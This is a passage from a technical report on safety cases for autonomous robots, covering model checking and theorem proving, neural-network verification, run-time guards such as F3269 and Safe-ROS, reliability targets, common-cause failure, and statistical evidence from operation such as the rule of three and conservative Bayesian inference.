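where `G` means "at every point", `=>` means "implies" and `sw=0` is Patrol mode. It requires that whenever the robot gets a warning in Patrol mode, it later enters Caution mode. The property for critical radiation has the same fault and needs the same correction.

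The published model also fails the corrected formula, but for a different reason. Driving on and switching mode are separate steps in the model, and PRISM chooses among the available steps with equal probability. After a warning on the way, the robot is therefore as likely to drive to the next waypoint as to switch mode first. If it drives on, the next reading overwrites the warning. The same can happen after a critical reading. The engineers could repair the model by letting the robot move only after the wrapper has dealt with the latest reading. The original formula could not have exposed this problem, because it is false whether or not the wrapper works.

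Other results from this model also need care. A robot that stops in Emergency Retrieval mode stays there forever, so its mission never counts as finished. PRISM defines an expected total as infinite when the end is not certain, so the "expected number of moves" is infinite even though the robot can make at most four. The battery starts full and loses at most 20 percentage points per move, so it cannot fall below the 30% threshold before the last move. Any formula about how the robot reacts to a low battery during the mission is therefore true only because the battery never gets low. Engineers call such a result vacuous, and can guard against it by first checking that the model can reach a low-battery state during the mission.

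The two models also disagree. A wrapper that passes the FDR check on speed commands cannot respond to a safe reading by reducing speed, but in the PRISM model the robot never returns from Caution to Patrol, no matter how many safe readings follow. Fisher and colleagues call consistency between models of the same system an open question. Anyone can find and correct these faults because the whole PRISM model is public, which is a good reason for a safety case to include its models as well as their results.

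### From results to a safety case

A plug-in by the same team turns PRISM's results into a GSN argument. Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties, the plug-in runs PRISM and creates a top goal that the properties hold, a strategy for addressing them one by one, and a goal for each property. Each property's formula becomes context for its goal, and PRISM's result becomes the solution. Engineers still link FDR's results by hand. A scheme for reopening goals once the robot is in service is future work.

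This automation helps keep the diagram up to date, but a mistaken formula will also appear in the diagram. Reviewers need to read the formula itself, and some will need help.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make such mistakes less likely. Engineers fill in a sentence template, and software turns the sentence into a formula, sends it to FDR, PRISM or the theorem prover Isabelle, and puts the result into the safety case. Filling in a template takes 5 to 10 minutes per requirement, but saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing the formula and another minute or two of updating the case, so the main benefit is probably fewer errors rather than less work. The generated formulas gave the same verdicts as those earlier researchers had written by hand for the same models.

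The templates do not remove the problem with traces. One template has the form "When A occurs, B shall also be seen". FDR checks it in the traces model. After A, the check fails if anything except another A happens before B, but passes if nothing happens at all. Yan and colleagues use this template for a painting robot that charges paint particles with high voltage, which can cause sparks and start a fire. The controller has to set the voltage to zero when its 24-volt supply goes off. A controller that froze at that moment would pass the check even though the voltage would stay on, which is the hazard the requirement addresses.

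Another template for deadlines solves this. It uses a version of CSP in which the passing of a unit of time is an event. If the deadline is two units, any sequence in which a third unit passes without the command is forbidden, and the traces check can detect it. Engineers should use this template for any command that prevents harm. It also requires them to decide how soon the command must come.

A formula can be correct and still state the wrong requirement. In another of the four case studies, a robot delivers mail between offices and must not run out of power on the way. Its diagram has 8 states, which become 643,972 in PRISM, and checking each of the eight offices takes about 40 seconds. The three requirements are that the chance of running out of power at any one office is below 50%, that the robot makes more than eight moves on average before running out, and that it has at least one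 path on which it never gets stuck. A robot that was certain to run out eventually could meet all three. If it was equally likely to run out at each of the eight offices, the chance at any one would be 12.5%, which meets the first requirement.

For an underwater vehicle, Yan and colleagues used Isabelle because the model contains real-number parameters that FDR cannot handle directly. They used it to prove that the software meant to prevent collisions never deadlocks, which is a much weaker claim than saying the vehicle never collides. They acknowledge that their models are small, with diagrams of 5 to 25 states, and do not represent industrial projects.

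### Proving that a moving robot avoids collisions

A proof about collisions has to include the robot's motion as well as its software. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, combine control decisions with differential equations for motion and use the theorem prover KeYmaera. Their robot drives forward along curves among obstacles that may move in any direction, up to a maximum speed *V*. At each decision it may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is further away than

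*D* = *v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε(*v* + *V*))

Otherwise it brakes. *v* is the robot's speed, *b* the braking it can always achieve, *A* its maximum acceleration, and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The rest allows for the delay, because the robot may accelerate throughout ε and then have to brake from a higher speed, while the obstacle keeps approaching. If the obstacle stands still and the robot does not accelerate, *D* reduces to the stopping distance in the rover's speed requirement.

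Suppose a delivery cart moves at 1 m/s, accelerates at up to 1 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² and makes a decision at least every 0.2 seconds, among people who walk at up to 1.5 m/s. Then *D* is 1.78 m. If a wet floor halves the braking, *D* rises to 3.04 m. A cart that still used 1.78 m could hit someone, and the proof would remain correct, because it assumes that the cart can brake at 2 m/s².

The proof leaves these quantities as symbols, so engineers can put in new values without redoing it. The proof also applies to any method of choosing a route, so a learned planner could steer the cart, provided that simpler software checked each choice against *D*.

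Mitsch and colleagues prove several versions of safety, which differ in how much they require of the robot:

- **Static safety:** the robot never hits an obstacle that stands still.
- **Passive safety:** the robot is never moving when it and an obstacle collide. The formula for *D* gives this version.
- **Passive friendly safety:** the robot also leaves an approaching obstacle enough room to stop.
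- **Passive orientation safety:** the robot is responsible only for obstacles in the area its sensors cover.

The choice of safety definition affects the hazard analysis. A robot with passive safety may stop directly in front of a forklift. Passive friendly safety adds the forklift's stopping distance to *D*. If the forklift is travelling at 3 m/s and its driver takes a second to react, then brakes at 2 m/s², that adds 5.25 m. A robot that never moves satisfies all these definitions, so the team also proved that a safe robot can still reach its goal and get through intersections.

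Further proofs allow for limited errors in the robot's braking and in its measurements of position and speed. They cover a person who is a few centimetres from the measured position, but not one the robot fails to detect, such as a kneeling fitter its camera doesn't recognise.

The assumptions can also leave out the danger altogether. Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi (2019) do this deliberately in *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots*, in the first of three models of a mobile robot. Its only variable, "harm", starts as false, and the robot's only action leaves it unchanged. The robot is therefore provably harmless in the model, but they say this is nowhere near a compelling argument.

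The second model adds places that other objects may occupy, and the third adds route planning and emergency braking. If every step in a more detailed model matches a step in the simpler one, and the assumptions do not become stricter, the safety guarantees carry over. Guarantees that the robot makes progress may not carry over, so engineers have to prove them again. Even the third model assumes that nothing enters the robot's route within its minimum braking distance. In the rover's plant, this would exclude a fitter who steps out from behind a pipe, which is one of the situations the safety case most needs to address.

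### What can be proved about neural networks

Tools can also prove properties of neural networks. Many of these tools take a range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed. If even the worst output within those limits is acceptable, the property holds for every input in the range. If the limits are too loose to decide, the tool can split the range and repeat the calculation on each part.

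*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks in an annual competition. The table lists some of them and their sizes. The tools attempted tasks of these sizes but did not necessarily succeed at them.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The simulated drone remains stable |
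| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Outputs stay within limits over whole ranges of inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same when every pixel value changes slightly |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Similar |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | About 150,000 | The label stays the same when between one and all pixels change |

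SMIRK's pedestrian detector, with about 7.5 million parameters, is within this range of sizes. Specifying the property to prove is harder. Nobody can write a formula for "an image that contains a kneeling fitter", so proofs about image networks usually concern small changes to particular pictures. For the vision transformers, the largest permitted change is 1/255 of the brightness scale, the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record. A cloud of steam changes an image far more than that. The networks may also be inaccurate to begin with. These two transformers label only about 60% of unaltered test pictures correctly.

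Some tasks work around the problem by attaching a second network that generates the images. In one task, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the scene. The tool has to prove that the estimated distance stays close to the true one. This property is much closer to what a safety case needs, but the proof applies to generated images, and real ones may look different.

For now, proof is most useful for small networks whose inputs are physical measurements. If a network set the rover's speed based on the rover's current speed and its distance from the nearest object, engineers could try to prove that the network always commands a stop when the object is too close. A proof would cover the whole range of speeds and distances, which no number of tests could do.

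Verification tools can give wrong answers. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and it includes a task designed to test the verifiers. When a tool finds that a network violates a property, it supplies an input that anyone can run through the network to confirm the violation. A finding that no such input exists is harder to check, so a safety case that relies on one should also include evidence about the tool, such as agreement with a second tool that uses a different method.

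### Connecting the proof to the machine

A safety case that cites a proof has to support three further claims. The table applies them to the rover.

| Claim | How it could be false | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model matches the machine | The model reacts to each sensor reading, but the real software sometimes skips one | Trial logs that contain no sequence the model forbids; measured delays |
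| The property matches the hazard | The formula requires a command to stop, but the hazard is a rover that keeps rolling | A link from each formula to a hazardous scenario; a second engineer's translation of the formula back into English |
| The assumptions hold on site | The floor is more slippery, or the forklifts faster, than the proof assumes | Braking tests on the worst floors; measured speeds in the aisles; checks while the rover runs |

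Gleirscher and colleagues also require an argument, possibly based on simulation and tests, that the model faithfully represents the controller and its surroundings, but their paper does not cover it. This argument is difficult to make. Fisher and colleagues expect any finite description of the real world to be incorrect in some way. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* recommends linking proofs, simulation and physical tests so that each can support or correct the others. For example, if a rover takes 0.3 seconds to react in a trial but the proof assumes 0.2, the engineers have to change the software or use the longer delay in the proof.

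An easy way to test a property is to introduce a fault into the model on purpose. The engineers could delete the command that stops the nuclear robot after a critical reading, then run the traces check again. If the model still passed, the check would be too weak to support the claim on its own.

Proof also changes what the engineers have to measure. To claim with 95% confidence that the rover's brakes fall short of the assumed value in at most 1 stop in 10,000, they need about 30,000 stops without a shortfall. The rover can make one stop a minute without waiting to meet anyone, so this takes 500 hours, or about three weeks, instead of 250 days. The stops would have to cover the same mix of floors, loads and tyre wear as real patrols. The engineers still need encounters with people to measure how often the cameras miss them.

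## Guards and monitors that act while the robot runs

However thorough the tests and proofs, the rover's cameras will eventually miss someone. The main design choice is how to protect that person. Engineers can improve the cameras and planning software until the robot's own decisions are reliable enough to support the safety claim, or they can add a guard and base the claim on that. A guard is a simple, separate device or program that can override the main controller.

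### Two designs for a storage pond

Anderson and Dennis work through both options for their hypothetical robot, a boat that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel and navigates with a learned image classifier. They put the radiation dose from a collision at less than 2 millisieverts, and would accept the same kinds of protection for doses up to 20 millisieverts.

The simpler design surrounds the boat with flexible whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it presses a microswitch, which opens a safety relay and cuts the power to the propellers. Engineers can list the ways such a chain might fail and calculate how often it will.

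In the other design, software prevents the collision. The classifier and an independent collision sensor, such as an ultrasonic sensor or laser scanner, both look for obstacles, and a detection by either triggers a response ("one-out-of-two" voting). A controller made of explicit rules then chooses how to avoid the obstacle, and engineers can use a model checker to explore what those rules would do.

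This kind of vote favours caution. Suppose the classifier misses 1 obstacle in 100 and the sensor misses 1 in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only 1 time in 100,000. But their false alarms add up, so if each raises one per 100 hours, the boat steers around a nonexistent obstacle about every 50 hours. Anderson and Dennis consider it infeasible to claim any reliability for the classifier, so in this example their safety case could use only the sensor's miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The classifier may still prevent some collisions, and it cannot cancel the sensor's alarm.

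| | Whisker guard (Method 1) | Rule-based controller (Method 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an obstacle | Cuts the power on contact | Steers away before contact |
| What the safety case can claim | Predictable behaviour and a calculated failure rate | Proved properties of the rules, plus failure rates for the sensor and controller |
| What it costs | The boat loses the ability to avoid obstacles by itself | Much more development and independent checking |
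| Readiness in 2023 | Usable straight away | Usable in the medium term, if suitable tools appear |

A safety case that relies on the whisker guard must still show that the boat usually avoids obstacles, because frequent bumps would wear out the switches and tempt operators to disable them.

Anderson and Dennis blamed the available tools, not the method, for the fact that only the whisker guard was ready. MCAPL, the framework they would use to check the controller, is academic software that depends on Java, and they would prefer a language and operating system made for safety-critical work. They also knew of no tool that could check whether the controller's actual program would meet a deadline. They proposed a timer that triggers a default action, such as cutting the power, if the controller does not respond in time, so the sophisticated design may need the simple one as a backup.

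### What has changed since 2023

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a rule-based safety program on a physical robot, a wheeled machine for inspecting nuclear stores. The program has one rule, which is to stop the robot if its laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A small piece of software between the navigation system and the motors then replaces every speed command with zero. In laboratory tests, the team moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped each time.

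This is real progress, but like the whiskers, the program can stop the robot but not steer it. It also shares a laser scanner and a computer with the navigation system. Benjumea and colleagues accept this for a demonstration but want separate hardware in a final version.

The model checker proved only that whenever the program records that an obstacle is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. The property sets no deadline, and the program records a stop as soon as it sends the command, without measuring whether the wheels are still turning. The property would therefore hold even for a robot with no brakes. The 5 cm threshold also requires the robot to move slowly. A robot that takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s² can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 0.2 m/s or less.

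The judgement of 2023 therefore mostly still holds. Yan and colleagues can check deadlines in models of robot software, but Benjumea and colleagues leave timing checks on their own program to future work. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 workshop that Dennis attended, still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Wherever a simple action makes the robot safe, the simple guard remains the easier basis for a safety claim for a company that wants to deploy a robot now.

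### Taking over in time

Run-time assurance generalizes this idea. A monitor watches the machine, and a trusted fallback takes over when a limit is near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

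Human-operated machines can have guards too, as in this case, where the main controller was a person. But an F-16 pilot who is awake handles many dangers that the system does not cover, and a robot has nobody on board to do that.

The fallback has to take over while it can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. They therefore distinguish the states in which the car is not touching the wall from the smaller set in which it can still avoid the wall. A guard has to keep the machine inside the smaller set.

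The rover's trigger distance therefore depends on its brakes. Suppose the rover drives at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and brakes at 2 m/s² on a dry floor and 1 m/s² on a wet one. It needs 45 cm to stop on the dry floor and 70 cm on the wet one, even if the person stands still. A touch bumper would have to stick out 70 cm. At 0.3 m/s, about 11 cm would be enough. So the company can have a slow rover with a very simple guard, or a faster one whose guard includes a laser scanner and needs more evidence.

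A guard can intervene without stopping the robot. Some designs hand control to a backup controller. Others change the main controller's command only as much as safety requires. For example, if the planner commands 1 m/s where only 0.6 m/s is safe, the rover could continue at 0.6 m/s. This causes less disruption, but the guard needs a good model of how the rover moves.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guard gets no harder to verify as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not verify the guard again when they update that controller. This is a large advantage for a robot whose software changes every few weeks. They also warn that engineers using run-time assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

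### The aviation standard

In aviation, a published standard describes how to build such a system. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, is mainly for drones that contain software or hardware without the usual evidence of reliability. ASTM is an international standards organisation, and its own catalogue page lists the 2021 edition as active. F3269 does not apply to industrial rovers, but its division of the work does:

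| Part in F3269 | What it does | Possible equivalent in the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the machine in normal operation | Navigation software |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use them | A program that rejects frozen or impossible scanner readings |
| Safety monitor | Decides when the fallback must take over | A comparison of the measured distance with the stopping distance |
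| Switch | Passes on commands from only one source | A relay that cuts off the navigation software |
| Recovery function | Keeps the machine within safe limits | Brakes |

Under F3269, engineers set two limits. Crossing the inner limit, called the trigger threshold, activates the recovery function, and crossing the outer limit counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The gap between the limits has to allow for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

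Engineers must also work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one recovery function can deal with it. On an icy ramp, the rover's scanner might detect a fitter but the brakes might fail to hold. The ramp is then outside the coverage, and the rover must not go there.

An appendix to F3269 treats the pilot of a crewed aircraft as the "unassured function" in a system like the F-16's. A pilot's licence is a kind of evidence, but it does not fully address how people fail, for example by becoming disoriented. Treating the pilot this way reverses the usual safety case for a human-operated machine, which relies heavily on the operator's competence. It suggests that a guard may be worth adding to some of those machines too.

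F3269 does not set a reliability figure for the guard. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, write in their paper *ASTM F3269* that the trusted parts need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed without them. The evidence must therefore be just as rigorous, but it is easier to produce because the guard's parts are simpler.

### How reliable the rover's guard must be

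The rover's illustrative figures show how much a guard has to do. The navigation system misses 1 person in 10,000 encounters, and the rover has five encounters an hour. The guard therefore has to act about once every 2,000 hours, or 500 times in a million hours. Assume, pessimistically, that every miss injures someone unless the guard works. The target allows one injury per million hours, so the guard may fail in at most

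1 ÷ 500 = 0.002

of its demands, or 2 in 1,000. A rover that works an eight-hour shift on 250 days a year runs for 2,000 hours, so its guard has to act about once a year. In that case, IEC 61508 grades the guard by its chance of failure on each demand, and 2 in 1,000 falls within SIL 2.

The engineers should ask for a numerical failure limit as well as a SIL grade. SIL 2 permits up to 1 failure in 100 demands, which would mean five injuries per million hours. If the rover runs day and night, the guard has to act about four times a year, and at that frequency the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. The SIL 2 limit is then one per million hours, which just meets the target if each failure injures at most one person before somebody repairs the guard.

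Regular tests matter because a guard can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a hidden fault disables the guard once in a million hours on average, and staff test it every 2,000 hours. A fault then lasts 1,000 hours on average, so the guard is out of action 0.1% of the time. That uses half of the permitted 2 in 1,000. A quick test at the start of each shift would reduce this downtime to almost nothing.

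Such tests do not find every fault. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), which compares ways of calculating these figures, allows for faults that only a real demand reveals. If the rover stops for a cardboard box, its scanner and brakes work, but the scanner may still miss a fitter in black trousers. The limit of 2 in 1,000 has to include those misses, which a supplier's SIL certificate for the electronics may not cover.

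The guard's target also depends on the navigation system's miss rate. If an update raised that rate to 1 in 1,000, the guard would have to act every 200 hours and could fail only 2 times in 10,000. The engineers would not have to verify the guard again, but they would need evidence that it meets the stricter limit. They therefore still need the test of 30,000 encounters that supports the miss rate.

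### When one weakness defeats both protections

The calculation assumes that the guard is no more likely to fail when navigation misses someone than at any other time. Common-cause failure breaks this assumption. Suppose that in 1% of misses, a shared weakness also defeats the guard. The number of injuries in a million hours is then

500 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002) ≈ 6

which is six times the target. A more reliable guard would hardly help. Even if it never failed for any other reason, the shared weakness would still cause five injuries.

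Shared weaknesses can be physical, electronic or in the engineers' assumptions:

| Shared weakness | How it defeats both protections | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud of steam | It hides a person from the cameras and from a laser scanner | Add a touch bumper and limit the speed |
| One computer | A crash stops the navigation software and the guard together | Run the guard on separate hardware with its own power supply |
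| A slippery floor | The brakes work badly, whichever system applies them | Set the trigger distance for the worst permitted floor |
| A mistaken assumption | Two teams both expect people to stand upright | Have someone who knows the site review both designs |

According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and the device that monitors it. Engineers have to analyse both common causes of failure and "cascading" failures, in which a fault in one part makes the other fail. If they can show this independence, they can treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, and the monitor takes on the SIL that the component would otherwise have needed. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that participants in the Manchester workshop also expected evidence from tests that the AI and the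 safety system are independent.

Counting how often navigation and the guard fail together in service would take far too long. The engineers would need about 3,000 navigation misses, all caught by the guard, to show with 95% confidence that a shared weakness affects at most 1 miss in 1,000. At one miss every 2,000 hours, that would take 6 million hours of operation. They can learn more by using dummies to restage for the guard the test situations in which navigation missed someone. They would learn little about a shared weakness from random encounters, because most would be easy for both systems.

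Separate safety software gives limited protection if it relies on the same sensors as the navigation system. The safety program in *Safe-ROS* is written in a different programming language from the navigation system, so the same coding mistake is unlikely to affect both. But if the laser scanner they share does not detect a glass door, neither system can detect it.

### Monitors for broken assumptions and unfamiliar inputs

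A guard against collisions needs only a distance and a speed, but other dangers are harder to measure, such as a scene that differs from everything in the camera system's training data. Run-time monitors are programs that check during operation whether a requirement or an assumption of the safety case still holds. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide this monitoring among an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard in their argument templates for autonomous systems. On the rover, the environmental guard might check the floor temperature, the health guard might check whether the camera is still sending new images, and the behaviour guard might check whether the rover is keeping to its speed limit.

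Monitors work best when engineers can state the assumption as a measurement. The rover could calculate its deceleration every time it stops and reduce its speed if the brakes fall short of the value in the safety case. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for removing space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, including where and how hard it may grip. Monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. Physical trials also exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

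Detecting unfamiliar inputs is much less reliable. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five such detectors on a robot-control model that completed only 40% of its tasks. The detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.70 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successful runs it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. A detector that scores 0.70 could miss 30% of failures and raise a false alarm in 30% of successful runs. One of the five scored between 0.63 and 0.78 in separate tests on a physical robot.

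Monitors made for a particular task can do better. *RoboMonitor* (2026) caught 11 of 12 failures in a simulated sorting task and 15 of 18 when a physical robot packed reels. It triggered no false recoveries in 40 trials of each task. But missing 3 of 18 failures is about 80 times the miss rate allowed for the rover's guard, and with only 40 physical trials, the true rate of false recoveries could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. These were also failures to complete a task, which a robot can often correct by trying again. Each check took about 0.2 seconds, during which a rover moving at 1 m/s travels 20 cm.

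A monitor can also score well on the usual measures even when its alarms come late. *EgoOddball* (2026) reanalyses published results for Sentinel, a set of monitors for robots that handle objects. It compares the monitors with a timer that raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than nearly all successful ones. The timer scored between 0.89 and 1.00, and no version of the main monitors was clearly better. One of them scored only 0.49 to 0.63 early in the runs. The analysis is exploratory and concerns how the results were scored, not whether the monitors are useful. But a timer cannot warn the rover about a fitter in its path, however well it scores, so a safety case should state how long before the harm each alarm came.

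How the robot responds to an alarm matters as well as how accurate the alarm is. SMIRK ignores any object that its anomaly detector rejects, whereas the rover should slow down near such an object. A monitor used this way can reduce risk even if it misses many cases, but on present evidence the engineers should not lower the calculated injury rate by much because of it.

### The cost of false stops

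Engineers can make almost any monitor catch more dangers by making it more sensitive, but it will also raise more false alarms. F3269 recommends specifying an acceptable false-alarm rate but leaves the figure to the designer. *RAPT* (2026) tests a monitor for humanoid robots with false alarms fixed at 0.5% of runs. In simulation, the monitor's detection rate for abnormal situations was 34 percentage points higher than that of its best rival. The gap was smaller on a common measure that covers all false-alarm rates, so a monitor that scores well on that measure may still perform poorly at the false-alarm rate a company can tolerate.

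Suppose the rover's guard stops it unnecessarily in 0.5% of encounters, or once every 40 hours. A necessary stop occurs once every 2,000 hours, so staff would see about 50 false stops for each one that protects somebody, and might reasonably conclude that the guard is faulty. If they switched it off for 1% of operating hours, the expected number of injuries would rise to six times the target, as with the shared weakness.

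False stops can also injure people directly. One false stop every 40 hours adds up to 25,000 in a million hours. If only one of them led to an injury, perhaps because a forklift ran into the stationary rover, that alone would use up the target. The engineers should therefore count injuries from false stops in the same total as injuries from failures to detect people.

*RESCUE* (2026) provides a way to test a monitor together with the action it triggers. Its experiments cover 1,562 runs of robots controlled by large learned models, with 128,340 simulated alternatives that show what an intervention would have changed. Some monitors that scored well at predicting failures were not worth acting on once false alarms, timing, how common failures are, and the drawbacks of intervening were taken into account. For a safety case, comparing outcomes with and without the intervention is more useful than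 a detection score, if the simulated alternatives are realistic.

Engineers also have to test what happens when the protection fails. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends introducing late alarms, sensor faults, disabled monitors and unavailable backup controllers. For the rover, one test would be to unplug the guard's scanner during a patrol and check that the rover stops instead of treating missing readings as an empty aisle.

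### When stopping is dangerous

A successful stop can still endanger the people who recover the robot. In the nuclear store modelled by Abeywickrama and colleagues, whoever fetches a robot stopped in Emergency Retrieval mode may have to enter the area with the critical radiation reading. *Safe-ROS* has a similar limitation, and Benjumea and colleagues call for a fuller safety argument that defines safe states and recovery procedures.

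Engineers can sometimes make stopping safe by restricting where the robot goes. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that flies over unpopulated areas. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the guard ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated one. The company may lose the aircraft, but the fallback can stay simple.

Some robots need a more capable fallback than a relay that cuts the power. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects mines, where it has no satellite navigation. If it loses its radio signal, it has to retrace its path and land safely, without hitting the walls or, in the worst case, starting a fire or an explosion. This fallback depends on working sensors and a reliable estimate of the drone's position, so it needs far more evidence than the relay does.

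A car on a fast road also has to weigh the risk of hitting something ahead against the risk of being hit from behind. Suppose that driving into a real obstacle would do 20 times as much harm, on average, as stopping for nothing. If the car can only drive on or brake to a halt, it should brake when the chance that the obstacle is real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. With no traffic behind, an unnecessary stop does less harm, so the car should brake on weaker evidence. To apply this rule, the car has to detect the traffic behind it and estimate how likely the obstacle is to be real. If learned components do this, the safety claim again depends partly on the autonomy that the guard was supposed to make less important.

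## Evidence from operation and what the statistics can show

Once a robot is in service, every hour it works without injuring anyone is further evidence that it is safe. This evidence covers the whole robot, including its guards, in the place where it works, so engineers don't have to argue that a simulator or a model resembles reality. But injuries are rare, so it takes a very long time to learn much about them.

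### The rule of three

The calculation behind the rover's 30,000 encounters also works in reverse: engineers can start from a clean record and find the highest failure rate that it leaves plausible. If a robot has the same small chance *r* of injuring someone in every hour, whatever happened before, they find that rate after *n* injury-free hours by solving

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*

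Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

The rover's illustrative target is one injury per million hours, so the company needs three million injury-free hours to show directly that the rover meets it. One rover would take 342 years to accumulate those hours, and a fleet of 100 would take almost three and a half. A plan that allows one injury needs about 4.7 million hours.

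A rover that exactly meets its target has only a 5% chance of completing three million hours without an injury, while one ten times safer has a 74% chance. The company can therefore expect to prove its claim this way only if the rover is much safer than the target requires.

For cars, the best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016) by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that they are no deadlier than human drivers, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. If their death rate were 20% below the human one, showing that they are better would take about 5 billion miles. These distances seemed out of reach at the time. As late as 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational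 Testing* by Zhao, Salako and colleagues put the test mileage of Waymo, an American robotaxi company, at just over 20 million.

A shorter test provides very little evidence about the death rate. After 100,000 miles without a death, the upper bound is 3,000 deaths per 100 million miles, about 2,750 times the human rate. A car 100 times as deadly as a human driver would still have a 90% chance of driving that far without killing anyone. A minimum test mileage, such as California requires for permits, can expose faults that appear every few thousand miles, but it cannot show that fatal crashes are rare.

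### Adding what the engineers already know

The rule of three leaves out everything the engineers knew before the robot went into service, such as test results, proofs and the evidence for its guard. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The engineers first use it to judge how probable each possible failure rate is. These probabilities are called the prior, and the engineers update them with the operating record. They can then calculate the probability that the failure rate is low enough, which an ordinary test at 95% confidence does not give.

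A complete prior gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody knows that much about a new robot. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a record contains few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on what the engineers assumed to complete the prior. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than our design goal". It then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

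Let ε be the design goal, θ the engineers' confidence that the robot meets it, and *p* the failure rate that the company wants to rule out. If the record is clean, the worst prior has only two possibilities. With probability θ the robot only just meets its goal, and otherwise its failure rate is *p*, which is too high but as hard as possible to expose. After *n* clean miles, the confidence that the robot is good enough is at least

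*C* = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

In one example by Zhao and colleagues, *p* is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the design goal is a hundred times lower. The engineers are 90% confident that the car meets the goal, so the odds in its favour are 9 to 1 before it has driven a mile. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The distance needed is therefore

*n* ≈ ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (*p* − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

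or a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the engineers are only 10% confident at the start, it rises to 476 million miles. The table applies the same formula to other starting points and to the rover, assuming a hypothetical design goal of one injury per 10 million hours.

| Confidence before operation | Clean miles for the car | Clean hours for the rover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.7 million |
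| 50% | 273 million | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 144 million | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 830,000 |
| 95% | None | None |

The last row shows the obvious objection to the method, which is that the result depends heavily on the prior. A company that starts out 95% confident doesn't need to drive at all. One that starts at 90% already has most of the confidence it reports after 69 million miles. Those miles are a weak test, since a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would have a 47% chance of covering them without a death.

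Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that initial figure on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by established methods, and on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be sound. This is reasonable for a relay that cuts the power. But for a new kind of robot, there may be hardly any similar systems to count, and a company that wants to launch has a strong incentive to choose an optimistic figure.

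The objection is correct, but the method is still useful. The prior becomes a claim in the safety case that needs its own evidence, and a sceptical reviewer can repeat the calculation with a lower figure. With a prior of 50%, the distance the car must drive is almost the same as under the rule of three. The method also never supports a claim better than the design goal, however long the clean record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Bloomfield and colleagues, includes it as a way to reduce test mileage to a feasible level when confidence is already fairly high.

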